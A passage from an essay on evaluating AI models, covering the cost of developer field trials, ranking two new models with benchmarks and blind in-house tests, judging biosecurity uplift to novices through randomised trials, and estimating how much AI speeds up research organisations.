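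246 × 2 × $150 = $73,800

That is about 26 times the cost of the most expensive benchmark run, and it excludes the cost of the staff who recruited developers, checked the data and labelled the screen recordings. Repeating the measurement for a newer model would cost most of that amount again. At METR's later rate of $50 an hour, the developers would have cost $24,600, but the lower pay probably contributed to the selection effects in the second trial.

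The right design depends on how soon someone must decide and which mistake would be worse, so a more expensive design isn't better for every purpose.

### Ranking two new models this week

A company that has to choose between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 this week should rely mainly on benchmarks, because no field experiment can finish in time and benchmarks are most useful for ranking models.

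The company should first check that a benchmark still separates the top models. When Akhtar and colleagues calculated their saturation index, the leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, were spread over 11.4 points, giving a low index of 0.22. On the mathematics test Math-500, the scores were within one point of each other, giving an index of 0.92, so a lead on that test would mean almost nothing. The company would have to recalculate these figures with current scores because they are months old.

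The next step is to check that the models ran under the same conditions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at about 5% of the estimated cost. But Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

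Those nine tasks probably don't explain the lead. Astra would lose 5.5 points when scored on the same 113 tasks only if it had scored about 69 points above its own average on the other nine. The reasoning settings are a bigger problem for the cost comparison, since OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at "xhigh". Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Fable leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but that the top models all tie at 62 at xhigh. A company that ran Fable at xhigh instead of the maximum might lose a little quality and save a good deal of money.

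A test on the company's own work could overturn the benchmark ranking. Epoch AI's 17-point gap in Fable's favour makes this possibility worth taking seriously, although it rests on few tasks. The company could give both models the same 25 recent jobs, with the same budget, and have the people who normally receive such work pick the better result without knowing which model made it. If they prefer one model in 18 of the 25, chance alone is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.04). The test would take a few days. The graders should be people, because a small bias in an AI judge can reverse the result. In Schultzberg's example, a judge that is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25. Adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

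### Judging whether a model gives novices dangerous help

Here the main evidence should come from a randomised experiment on set tasks, with benchmarks as a first screen. Developers used to be able to argue from a low benchmark score that a model which knew less than experts was unlikely to be much help. They can no longer do so, because models now beat experts on most of the relevant tests. But a high score doesn't establish that a model would be much help. In the biology trial, AI made no detectable difference to novices' success on the main outcome.

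That trial also did not show that AI is safe. For a typical laboratory task, the interval around its pooled estimate included increases in the success rate of up to 2.62 times, which would raise a rate of 20%, for example, to about 52%. When a mistake could contribute to an outbreak, a developer should plan for the upper end of the interval, not the central estimate. The developer should also decide before the trial how large a gain would require stronger safeguards. A repeat of the same size could probably rule out a gain of 15 percentage points in the share of novices who complete all the core tasks, but not a doubling of that share, because so few novices complete them without AI.

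A new trial in which current models clearly helped novices would overturn the reassuring interpretation of the earlier trial. But developers shouldn't wait for one before they act. The earlier trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models no longer make several of the planning mistakes that held the novices back, which is already a reason to trust its result less.

A high benchmark score should cause less alarm if a trial large enough to rule out even a modest gain found none on more than one route to the same harm. Until then, keeping safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary means wrongly refusing some requests, but removing necessary ones could do far more harm, and the developer can't restore them if the model's weights are public.

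### Estimating how much AI speeds up a research organisation

For this decision, benchmark scores should carry the least weight. The best evidence would come from the organisation's own records, corrected by a small randomised comparison. The records include the heavy users who avoid trials, but they don't show how long each task would have taken without AI, which the randomised comparison can estimate.

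The hypothetical engineer spent 10 hours of a 40-hour week using an agent on work estimated to take 30 hours by hand. To check such estimates, the organisation draws a small random sample of these tasks from everyone's logs and pays similar engineers, who haven't seen the results, to do them without AI. If they need only 60% of the estimated time on average, the 30 hours become 18, and the engineer's whole week would have taken 48 hours by hand instead of 60, which lowers the estimated speed-up from 1.5x to 1.2x.

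Staff have already done the tasks in this sample, so they can't keep out the ones they most like using AI for. They also don't have to give up AI for half of their work. This method is still expensive for long tasks, and the organisation would still have to judge which tasks were worth doing. To compare two models, it could skip the work by hand and randomly assign each task to the newer or older model.

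Without published results of this kind, METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available evidence about a leading developer. It combined inside access with a benchmark index and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. A well-run internal sample could overturn the finding that AI was the main cause. If it showed that AI made researchers 1.2x as fast, the formula Kwa used would imply that progress sped up by only about 1.1x, so something other than AI would have to explain most of the acceleration. If it showed that AI made them about 2.5x as fast, that would fit METR's account.

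The first part could fail on its own if progress doubled on the index but hardly changed in the choice of research questions. Anthropic or METR could check for this by having outside researchers grade a random sample of projects from before and after October 2025, without telling them the dates.
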